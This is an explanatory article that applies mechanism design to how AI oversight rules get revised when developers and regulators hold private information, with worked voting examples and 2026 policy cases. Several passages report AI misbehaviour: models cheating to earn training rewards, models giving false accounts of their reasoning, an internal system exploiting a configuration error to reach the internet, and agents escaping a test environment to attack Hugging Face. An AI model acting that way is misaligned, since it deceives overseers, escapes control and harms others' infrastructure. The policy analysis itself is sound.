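# Agreeing to revise AI oversight rules when each party's capabilities are private information

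## Who has to agree, and what does each party know?

AI oversight rules are the laws, codes, agreements and published commitments that govern how companies develop, test and release advanced AI. Legislatures write some of them, and companies write others for themselves. Because AI systems change quickly, the rules have to change too, and many changes need the consent of the organisations that must follow them. A revision is a proposed replacement for all or part of the current rules. If the parties cannot agree on it, the current rules stay in force.

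Agreement is hard partly because the parties know different things. A developer knows what its unreleased models can do, and a regulator knows how many violations it could catch. Each has reasons to keep that information private, so each must guess what the others are withholding when it judges a proposed revision to the rules.

Mechanism design is the economic theory of how groups can reach decisions when their members hold private information. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, dates the field's pivotal moment to 1972, when Leonid Hurwicz asked what incentives people have to communicate what they know. The theory grew out of debates about markets and socialism, but its concepts apply to any group whose members will share information only when it serves them.

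### Why the rules need revising

Much AI regulation follows the model of product safety law, so a company takes on obligations when it puts a system on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined four American and European frameworks enacted or proposed in 2025 and found that this model fits poorly with how companies now work. Developers run highly capable systems in-house, where staff keep retraining them and connecting them to other systems. There may be no release date that could trigger an inspection, and a periodic assessment shows only what such a system was like on the day it was assessed.

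The speed of progress makes this worse. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying internal data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If that rate held and a rule were reviewed every two years, nearly four years' worth of progress at the earlier rate would occur between reviews.

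More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced systems, have raised the same concern. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in favour of developing tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development so that safety work can keep up. The signatories say that society may need time to strengthen oversight, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

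### What a developer knows

The most important information a developer can hide is the gap in capability between its internal models and the ones it sells. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The organisation uses the system for real work. Outsiders learn about a released model from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, whether or not the company cooperates, but they have none of these sources for an internally deployed model. Kwon and Casper call the resulting problem circular, because oversight requires information that only oversight could compel developers to disclose. An earlier primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), says that companies disclose a model's capabilities around the time of its release, but outsiders cannot tell whether internal systems go through the same assessment.

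In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones (relayed in Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean*, 2026). One of these models, a research version of Claude, helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. METR's investigation covered three internal Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which had finished training between July and October.

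Even after partial disclosure, outsiders have to guess a lot about a model's capabilities. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described Model 2, which was for internal use only, as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", an earlier Anthropic model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi tried to quantify the difference. On Anthropic's capability index, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, the jump was big, and the blogger presumed that for internal purposes the model was several releases ahead. A rival deciding whether to accept a new rule would want to know which estimate was right.

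The gap between what AI companies and outsiders know about AI capabilities may grow. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company with sole access to a system that speeds up research has a strong incentive to keep it private, and that some important systems may never be released to the public.

A developer's research speed is also private information, and for rules about the future it may matter more than the developer's current capabilities. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. It also withheld a small amount of relevant information from METR, as METR acknowledges in a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The internal models rule out the claim that the rate of progress has stayed the same apart from a single jump, but the same post points out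 that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to develop AI faster. The second reason deserves some weight, because full openness is not an obvious remedy if publishing a secret would speed up the race that the rules are meant to slow.

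A true public statement can also be less informative than the private version behind it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and described a higher overall figure as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

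Developers are also the first to learn of their own safety problems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, what is known about the technology's risks has come mainly from the companies. People familiar with the two companies' research told Axios that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that the most advanced ones sometimes give false accounts of their reasoning. Infobae reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an internal system exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. A developer that has seen such problems may privately favour stricter rules but prefer not to explain why.

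### What a regulator knows

Regulators have private information too, because a regulator knows roughly how good it is at detecting violations. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual situation, in which the regulator cannot look inside a model and has to judge it by its behaviour on a finite set of tests, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another. A developer that does not know how many tests the regulator runs, or how often they miss a violation, cannot tell how likely it or its rivals are to get away with one.

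An agency's enforcement resources are also private information. A law may allow the agency to demand code, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the agency must first know which companies to investigate, and it needs staff who can interpret what they receive. The agency knows how much less it can do in practice than the law allows. If it has few resources, it has an interest in looking stronger than it is, because looking strong deters cheating without extra spending.

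A government may have information that it cannot share. If a security agency runs classified tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, its officials may learn that a stricter rule is urgent but be barred from showing the evidence to the companies whose consent they want. Those companies might then find it hard to tell whether the regulator has alarming results or is just being cautious.

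### Types, beliefs and mechanisms

Economists call each possible version of a party's private information a *type*. For example, a developer may or may not have a model far more capable than anything on the market. Its type is High if it does and Low if it doesn't, and only the developer knows which. Each of the other parties has a *prior belief*, the probability it assigns to each type before anyone votes, reports or runs a test. A rival might think High and Low are equally likely.

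The theory usually treats these probabilities as *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. An opinion can be widely shared without being common knowledge. For example, researchers at every company might privately think that a slowdown could become necessary, while each supposes that the others disagree. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said one reason he signed *Pacing the Frontier* was that the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed.

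A *mechanism* is a procedure, such as a vote among developers, that turns what the parties report or do into a decision, and sometimes payments. Singh and colleagues study a more elaborate one, in which a company pays a fee to enter the market and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence caps the price the company may charge, depending on how its system does in tests. With a well-chosen menu, companies whose systems meet the standard expect to earn back more than the fee and enter, while the rest expect to lose money and stay out. A company's choice therefore shows whether its system meets the standard, without the company having to disclose this directly.

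A mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no type gains by misreporting when the others report truthfully. If a regulator asked developers for their internal test scores and put the heaviest duties on whoever reported the highest, the mechanism would probably not be incentive compatible, because a High developer could lighten its duties by claiming to be Low.

Myerson shows the problem with the sale of a single object. The seller values it at either $0 or $80, the buyer at either $100 or $20, and each possibility has probability 1/2. A mediator asks both for their values and, whenever the buyer's is higher, proposes a price halfway between the two. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose true value is $0 makes an average profit of $30 by admitting it, since the price is $10 or $50. By claiming $80 instead, the seller loses the sale to the $20 buyer but sells to the $100 buyer for $90, for an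 average profit of $45. The seller therefore gains by lying, so the procedure is not incentive compatible even though it looks fair.

Real negotiators bluff, but a theorem called the revelation principle justifies concentrating on incentive-compatible mechanisms, in which everyone tells the truth. For any equilibrium of any procedure (a pattern of behaviour from which nobody gains by departing alone), some incentive-compatible mechanism produces the same outcomes, however much bluffing the equilibrium involves. So if no incentive-compatible mechanism can deliver a certain result, no other format of negotiation can deliver it in equilibrium.

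The *participation constraint* requires that each type expect to do at least as well under the revision as by refusing it. A developer that expects a new testing rule to delay its best product and bring it nothing in return will not consent, so the constraint fails for that type.

Whether a revision is good for a party depends on when one asks. *Ex ante* means before anyone knows their own type, as when two developers settle rules for a generation of models that neither has begun to train. *Interim* means each party knows only its own type, as when both have tested their new models but neither has seen the other's results. *Ex post* means all types are known, as when both have published their full results. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compare six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage at which welfare is measured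 and in whether they account for incentive constraints.

Myerson's sale illustrates how much the stage can matter. A trader is eager if they would trade at many prices (the $0 seller and the $100 buyer) and reluctant otherwise. In one incentive-compatible plan, two eager traders always trade at $50. An eager and a reluctant trader trade with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the reluctant one no profit. Ex ante, each trader expects $16.67, and no other incentive-compatible plan would be better for both. At the interim stage, an eager trader expects $33.33 and a reluctant one expects nothing. Ex post, there is a one-in-twelve chance that the two have missed a worthwhile sale. A trader who would gladly have agreed to this plan in advance may see no point in it after learning that they are reluctant.

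### Formal unanimity and the practical veto

Unanimity means that every party must consent before the rules change, so each has a veto. Some agreements require this explicitly. Often the requirement is unwritten, and a party has a veto in practice because it can decline to sign or can leave. A developer might stay out of a voluntary code or move work to another country. Where duties begin only at release, it might keep its best models in-house. Infobae reports that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, though out of concern for safety.

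Formal and practical vetoes both enter the theory through the participation constraint, which Myerson interprets as a statement of property rights, meaning what each party can keep without making a deal. Under formal unanimity, one refusal leaves the current rules in force for everyone. With a practical veto, the others may go ahead without the party that refused, and what it gains by refusing then depends on what they do next.

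### Two developers and one revision

A small numerical example, invented for this reference, makes the argument easier to follow. Its figures are not estimates.

Two developers, A and B, each have High or Low capability with probability 1/2, and each knows only its own type. The probabilities are common knowledge. The draws are independent, so a developer learns nothing about its rival from its own type. Independence is a simplification, since a company that has made a breakthrough may well suspect that others are close behind. A stricter revision has been proposed, and it takes effect only if everyone consents.

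The payoffs measure how much better or worse off each developer would be under the stricter rules than under the current ones, which count as zero. If the two developers are equally capable, each gains 3, because development is safer and neither loses ground to the other, though both give up some speed. If they are unequal, the leader gets −5, because it loses much of its lead. The laggard gets +7, because development is safer and its rival is no longer so far ahead. A developer's payoff therefore depends on its rival's type as well as its own. Singh and colleagues leave this out of their licensing model by assuming that other providers' actions do not affect a provider's outcome.

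The regulator wants the revision in every case, so its consent is never in doubt, and the sums leave it out.

| A's type | B's type | Probability | A's payoff | B's payoff | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 1/4 | +3 | +3 | 6 |
| High | Low | 1/4 | −5 | +7 | 2 |
| Low | High | 1/4 | +7 | −5 | 2 |
| Low | Low | 1/4 | +3 | +3 | 6 |

All payoffs are in the same unit, which could be money, so they can be added. The developers together always gain from the revision. They gain 6 in total when they are equally capable and 2 when they are not, because then the laggard gains 7 and the leader loses 5.

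## Which AI oversight rules can change only with developers' consent?

In the example of developers A and B, the stricter revision takes effect only if both consent. Few AI oversight rules in force in late 2026 work that way. Legislatures can overrule the companies they regulate, and a company can rewrite its own policies without asking its rivals. Whether the example fits a real rule depends on who may propose a change, who can block it, and what the people deciding know about developers' capabilities.

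### Laws that can change without developers' consent

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the European Commission, the EU's executive, to amend this threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that skips the full lawmaking process.

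Developers have no vote on a delegated act. Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission must consult experts from each member state. The change then takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, objects within three months. Either body can also take this power away from the Commission, according to the AI Act Service Desk's summary of *Article 97*. The Commission can also classify a single model as a systemic risk without setting a new threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

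Even so, the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which was based on 2023 technology and which tens of models would soon exceed. The Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable for companies. An old rule can evidently last for years even when no developer can veto its replacement.

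The EU has been quicker to change the Act itself. The Act's first substantive amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as those in employment and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, gained powers to compel information and carry out inspections. Companies could lobby over these changes, but the EU did not need their consent.

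The Commission still needs to know what developers are doing. The amount of computation used in a training run is private information until the developer reports it, so the Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model meets the threshold. The Commission can check some of what they report. Since 2 August it has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that it can also draw on 60 independent experts and a tool for whistleblowers. But the unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), so for most models it will probably have to start from the developer's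 own documents.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions, including what counts as a frontier model. The department takes input from industry and others, but only the legislature can change the definitions, subject to the governor's veto. The state also relies heavily on what companies tell it. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so officials learn about an unreleased model from its developer, which has the most reason to play down the danger.

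### Rules that bind only those who sign

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The AI Office can organise a review of the code, but a company can decline to follow the revised version.

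That veto gives Meta limited leverage because the Act binds it whether or not it signs the code. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties. The participation constraint is that a company will sign only if it finds the code at least as good as this alternative, so the AI Office can win consent for a somewhat stricter code than it could if companies escaped those duties by not signing. It would lose this advantage if the code went far beyond the Act.

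No such law backs the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced this declaration on 9 November 2026. Six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. The leaders of Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone also attended (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas*, 2026), but their countries are not on Stanciuc's list of signatories.

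The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on existing frameworks. According to ABC Color, developers also promise to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to set up ways of shutting them down. The signatories will put non-sensitive evaluation results in a public repository. But the results that matter most to a rival or a regulator are likely to be sensitive, so much of the information about capabilities may stay private. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, which is one reason the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

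New parties can still join the agreement, but a stricter version would bind only the signatories that accepted it. Two of the largest AI developers have not accepted even the current version.

### Frameworks that one company can rewrite

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks describing which risks they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The same company proposes and approves each revision to its framework, so private information causes no disagreement over whether to adopt it, but outsiders have to guess why the company made the change.

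In February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause unilaterally if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' capabilities. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. No regulator, rival or customer had to agree to the change. A large developer that materially changes the framework it publishes under SB 53 must post the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's approval.

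Anthropic's argument shows how a rule that needs only one party's consent can still depend on what others do. A company may be willing to pause only if its rivals do too. A promise to pause on that condition is weaker when it is easy to revise, because rivals cannot safely slow down in return for a commitment that the company may withdraw in a few months.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, people at the leading companies began to call for slowing down together. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They did not ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination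 to pace automated research* quotes personal comments from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who did not know what form the tools should take, and Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good. Sawyer signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. The signatures are therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but they do little to show that those insiders would agree on when to use it.

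Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was a serious accident in July, when roughly 1,200 AI agents, most running an internal OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

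He proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its internal systems. Anthropic committed to this alone, and Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies match it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some forms of this coordination would need government support.
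3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Each step needs the consent of more parties than the one before. The second step is closest to the example of A and B. Holland & Knight suggest that in this step, a model that reached a certain capability, such as breaking into software on its own, might have to pass specified safety checks before its developer could develop it further. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

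The first replies were encouraging. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, though Nadella warned against letting a handful of companies control the frontier. By then, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable model for just over two weeks, without any agreement with its rivals.

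Nobody prevents an AI developer from pausing alone, as David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has pointed out. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes his post saying that if unreleased models were that frightening, their developers should act responsibly and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". But a short pause to fix a fault harms a developer much less than falling behind for a year, and the February change at Anthropic suggests that even a company inclined to caution will not promise a long pause on its own.

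Sacks also accused Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newer ones. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that the race was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself. If these critics are right about the effects of such rules, the payoffs in the example need to change, because the example assumes that stricter rules take away much of a leader's lead. If the rules preserved that lead instead, the leader would favor them and the laggard would have reason to refuse. Which case applies depends on how the revision is designed. A cap on the most advanced training runs mostly restrains leaders, whereas expensive compliance procedures are hardest on small companies.

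Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, called the companies' concerns a hoax, and argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Amodei had anticipated part of this objection and proposed tighter controls on exports of advanced chips to China, so that American companies could slow down and keep their lead (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*). Hsiao (2026), in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, reports that Chinese state media called the proposal a strategy to contain China, while European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

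Soon afterwards, on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control: monitoring models during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor, and oversight by a committee of the board. The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* quotes their concession that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

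The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". In the commentary *Incumbent Advantage*, AI Central objects that the accord has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties, and that every signatory already had the controls in question. If that is so, the accord was easy to sign because it changed little. Its signatories ranged from Amodei to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had dismissed the risks of AI as overblown, so a text both could accept was likely to be mild. Amodei told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Neither the accord nor the Paris Call limits the speed of development.

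### Why antitrust law makes agreement harder

Rivals in the United States who all want to slow down together still face a legal obstacle, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts apply one of two tests. They treat some agreements, such as those that fix prices or simply restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

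A court could see a pact to slow capability development as merely a restriction of output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it lawful. An agreement to do joint safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable, would be much easier to defend in court. But advocates of pacing want the companies to agree on the timetable.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the danger is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that the companies harmed their own case by talking about a slowdown instead of emphasising common safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. A different risk is that a joint safety standard can become a maximum as well as a minimum.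 In a European case described in the same article, carmakers who had worked together on technology to reduce emissions then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion.

Antitrust law also discourages the companies from sharing information about their capabilities. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, where American agencies said in 2014 that firms could generally share technical information about threats. Exchanging reports of model vulnerabilities or incidents is similar. Discussing model capabilities, release dates or training investment is riskier, because companies compete on these. But A and B would need this information to know which of the table's four rows they are in. The law therefore makes it harder for them to agree, apart from its effect on the agreement itself.

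The Justice Department could help by reviewing a proposed collaboration in advance and saying whether it intends to challenge it, and the antitrust agencies could help by publishing guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. But guidance governs only how the agencies use their own discretion, so a state or a private party could still sue.

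An exemption passed by Congress would give firmer protection. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, suspected them of trying to keep competitors out. Other current and former antitrust officials have said publicly that existing law already permits legitimate work on safety, and Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. They may be right about evaluators and incident reports, but it is much less clear that existing law permits a joint limit on training.

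Congress could also impose the limit. If a statute held every frontier developer to the same limit, the companies would not need to agree with one another, and none of them could veto it by staying out. Legislators would have to decide where to set the limit, though, and they know less about unreleased models than the companies do.

### Where one refusal is enough

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can block a change | What follows if a developer refuses |
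|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | European Parliament or Council | The new threshold applies anyway |
| SB 53 definitions | California's legislature | The governor, by veto | The new definitions apply anyway |
| EU Code of Practice | AI Office, with those who sign | Each company, for itself | It must meet the Act's duties another way |
| Paris Call and White House accord | Those who sign | Each signatory, for itself | Existing law still applies |
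| A company's safety framework | The company | Nobody outside it | The company keeps its old framework |
| Pacing agreement between rivals | The companies, probably with government support | Each company whose restraint the others require, and possibly a court | The others may abandon the agreement |

None of these rules formally requires every developer's signature, but pacing comes closest in practice. Two companies could agree to slow down without a third, but both would lose ground to the third, so one serious competitor's refusal may be enough to end the plan. The same is true of an agreement between countries, since no one can outvote the United States or China. The example of A and B applies here almost unchanged.

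A developer has no formal veto over changes to the Code of Practice, the Paris Call or the White House accord, but it may be able to block a change in practice by refusing to take part. How much its refusal matters depends on its capabilities, which the other parties may not know. The Paris Call can be useful for incident reporting without Google and Meta, but a limit on frontier training that did not bind them would be hard to justify to the companies that accepted it.

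A regulator that can change rules without developers' consent does not have to satisfy the participation constraint, at least for developers that cannot easily leave its market or keep their best models in-house. It still needs incentive compatibility, because being able to make a company obey does not by itself make the company report its capabilities honestly.

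## Why can a revision that helps everyone fail a unanimous vote?

Suppose developers A and B each vote yes or no on the stricter revision without seeing the other's vote. They vote after testing their new models, so each knows whether it is High or Low but can only guess its rival's type. If they had voted before either knew its own type, both would have accepted, because each would have expected to gain 2 (half of the joint expected gain of 4).

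### How A and B vote

A Low developer votes yes because it gains from the revision whether its rival is Low or High. It gains 3 if the rival is also Low and 7 if the rival is High, so it would expect to gain 5 if the revision were certain to pass.

A High developer gains 3 if its rival is also High but loses 5 if its rival is Low. If the revision were certain to pass, it would expect to lose 1. Its real prospects may be worse than that, because under unanimity its yes changes the outcome only when the rival votes yes too. A Low rival always does, but a High rival might not. If a High rival votes yes with probability p, a High developer that votes yes can expect

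½ × 3p + ½ × (−5) = 1.5p − 2.5.

This is −1 when p is 1 and lower when p is smaller, so High votes no whatever it expects another High developer to do.

So the revision passes only when both developers are Low, which happens a quarter of the time. They then gain 6 together, and the vote yields an expected joint gain of 1.5 instead of 4. (There is one other equilibrium, in which both developers always vote no because each expects the other to. A Low developer has nothing to lose by voting yes, so economists usually set such equilibria aside.)

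Private information accounts for only 1.5 of the missing 2.5. That loss occurs when both developers are High. Each would gain 3 from the revision and would vote yes if it knew the other was also High, but both vote no because they might be giving up a lead. The remaining 1 comes from cases where the developers are unequal. The leader would lose 5, so it would refuse even with full information, and the developers could recover this amount only if the laggard compensated the leader.

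The result depends on the probability, h, that a High developer assigns to its rival being High too. Agreement is hardest when the developer thinks it may be the only High one. If every type votes yes, High expects 3h − 5(1 − h), which is positive only when h is above 5/8. In the example h is 1/2, so High expects a loss. But a developer that has just made a breakthrough may suspect that its rival has made the same one. If it puts the chance above 5/8, there is an equilibrium in which every type votes yes and the revision always passes.

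### Why talking first does not help

A and B could try to fix this by telling each other their types before they vote. If they believed each other, two High developers would learn that they were equal, and both would vote yes.

A Low developer would then have a reason to claim to be High. If it admits to being Low, a High rival realises that it is ahead and votes no. A Low rival votes yes whatever it hears, so an honest Low developer gains 3 only when its rival is also Low, and its expected gain is ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it claims to be High, a High rival thinks they are equal and votes yes, and the Low developer gains 7. Its expected gain from lying is therefore ½ × 3 + ½ × 7 = 5.

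Every developer therefore claims to be High, so the claim carries no information. A High developer still thinks its rival is High with probability 1/2, below the 5/8 it would need to vote yes, so it votes no. Having Low developers tell the truth most of the time would not help, because once they were honest often enough for High developers to trust the claim, a Low developer would gain by lying.

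A rule that puts the heaviest duties on the most capable developers tempts companies to understate what their models can do, while a different rule may tempt them to exaggerate. Outsiders therefore cannot correct for dishonesty by assuming that it always runs in one direction. They have to work out what the company would gain from each claim under the proposed rule.

Economists have long disagreed about whether members of a group considering a change pool everything they know or rely only on what is already common knowledge. In *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, Serrano and Vohra (2005) let the vote determine how much information members share. They show that a group can vote out an existing rule only if some set of types meets three conditions. First, assuming everyone else who votes yes is also in the set, every type in it must expect to do at least as well under the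 alternative, and at least one must expect to do better. Second, types outside the set must not want to join it. Third, the alternative must give types in the set no reason to misreport.

The revision facing A and B does not depend on any reports, so the last condition holds automatically. The other two pick out the case in which the revision passes:

| Types that vote yes | Do they gain? | Would the other type want to join? |
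|---|---|---|
| High and Low | No, High expects to lose 1 | There is no other type |
| High only | Yes, 3 each | Yes, a Low developer would gain 7 |
| Low only | Yes, 3 each | No, a High developer would lose 5 |

A deal that only High developers accept would suit them perfectly if they could keep Low developers out. They can't, because a Low developer can vote yes and nobody can tell. (Nor does it help if A and B vote differently from one another: in any such arrangement, a High developer is still accepting too large a risk of facing a Low one.)

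Talk can help more in other settings. Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani study votes in which the players' preferences are private and one or both players may speak before voting. In their model, talk reveals some of this private information but not all of it. They have in mind cases such as juries and new partnerships, where the voters may share some aims. A and B are in a worse position, because a Low developer always wants a High rival to vote yes and so never has a reason to warn it. They might still do better with a procedure that ties the decision to what they say, for instance by sometimes keeping the current rules even when both claim to be High. A Low developer would then have less reason to claim to be High, but this procedure is a different proposal from the one they are voting on.

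### When the regulator has the secret

A revision can fail even if the developers know everything about each other. Suppose A and B know they are equally capable but don't know whether the regulator can enforce the stricter rules. If it can, each gains 3, as before. If it can't, each loses 4, because both slow down while less scrupulous competitors ignore the rules. If both assign probability e to the regulator being able to enforce the rules, each expects to gain 3e − 4(1 − e). They accept only if e is at least 4/7, or about 57%.

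The regulator knows whether it can enforce the rules, but it wants the revision either way, so it will say it can even if it can't. The developers therefore learn nothing from the assurance and fall back on what they believed before.

The developers can mistakenly reject a good revision or accept a bad one. If they think enforcement is 50% likely, each expects to lose 0.5, so they refuse. If the regulator could have enforced the rules, each has missed a gain of 3. If they think enforcement is 70% likely, each expects to gain 0.9, so they accept, with a 30% chance of ending up following rules that nobody can enforce.

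Serrano and Vohra describe a sale with the same structure. A seller knows whether an item is sound or worthless, while the buyer thinks the two equally likely. Suppose a sound item is worth $60 to the seller and $100 to the buyer. The owner of a sound item will not accept less than $60, and the owner of a worthless one would also accept that price. A buyer who pays $60 therefore gets something worth $50 on average, so the buyer declines. Sound items are never sold, although each sale would create $40 of value. A and B are in the buyer's position because they would accept slower development in exchange for enforcement but cannot tell whether they would get it.

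The argument weakens if a regulator would rather have no rule than one it is sure to fail to enforce, because its support for the revision would then be some evidence that it could enforce the new rule. But regulators often have reasons to want a rule adopted before they have the staff to enforce it, and outsiders can seldom judge their capabilities from public facts. For example, anyone can find out that the European Commission's model evaluation unit has 36 staff, but they can't tell from that number how many violations the unit would catch.

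The problem is likely to be worst in agreements between countries. A government that could use secret intelligence to detect hidden training runs would have trouble proving this to its own companies, since showing them the method might help others evade detection.

### Six standards of efficiency

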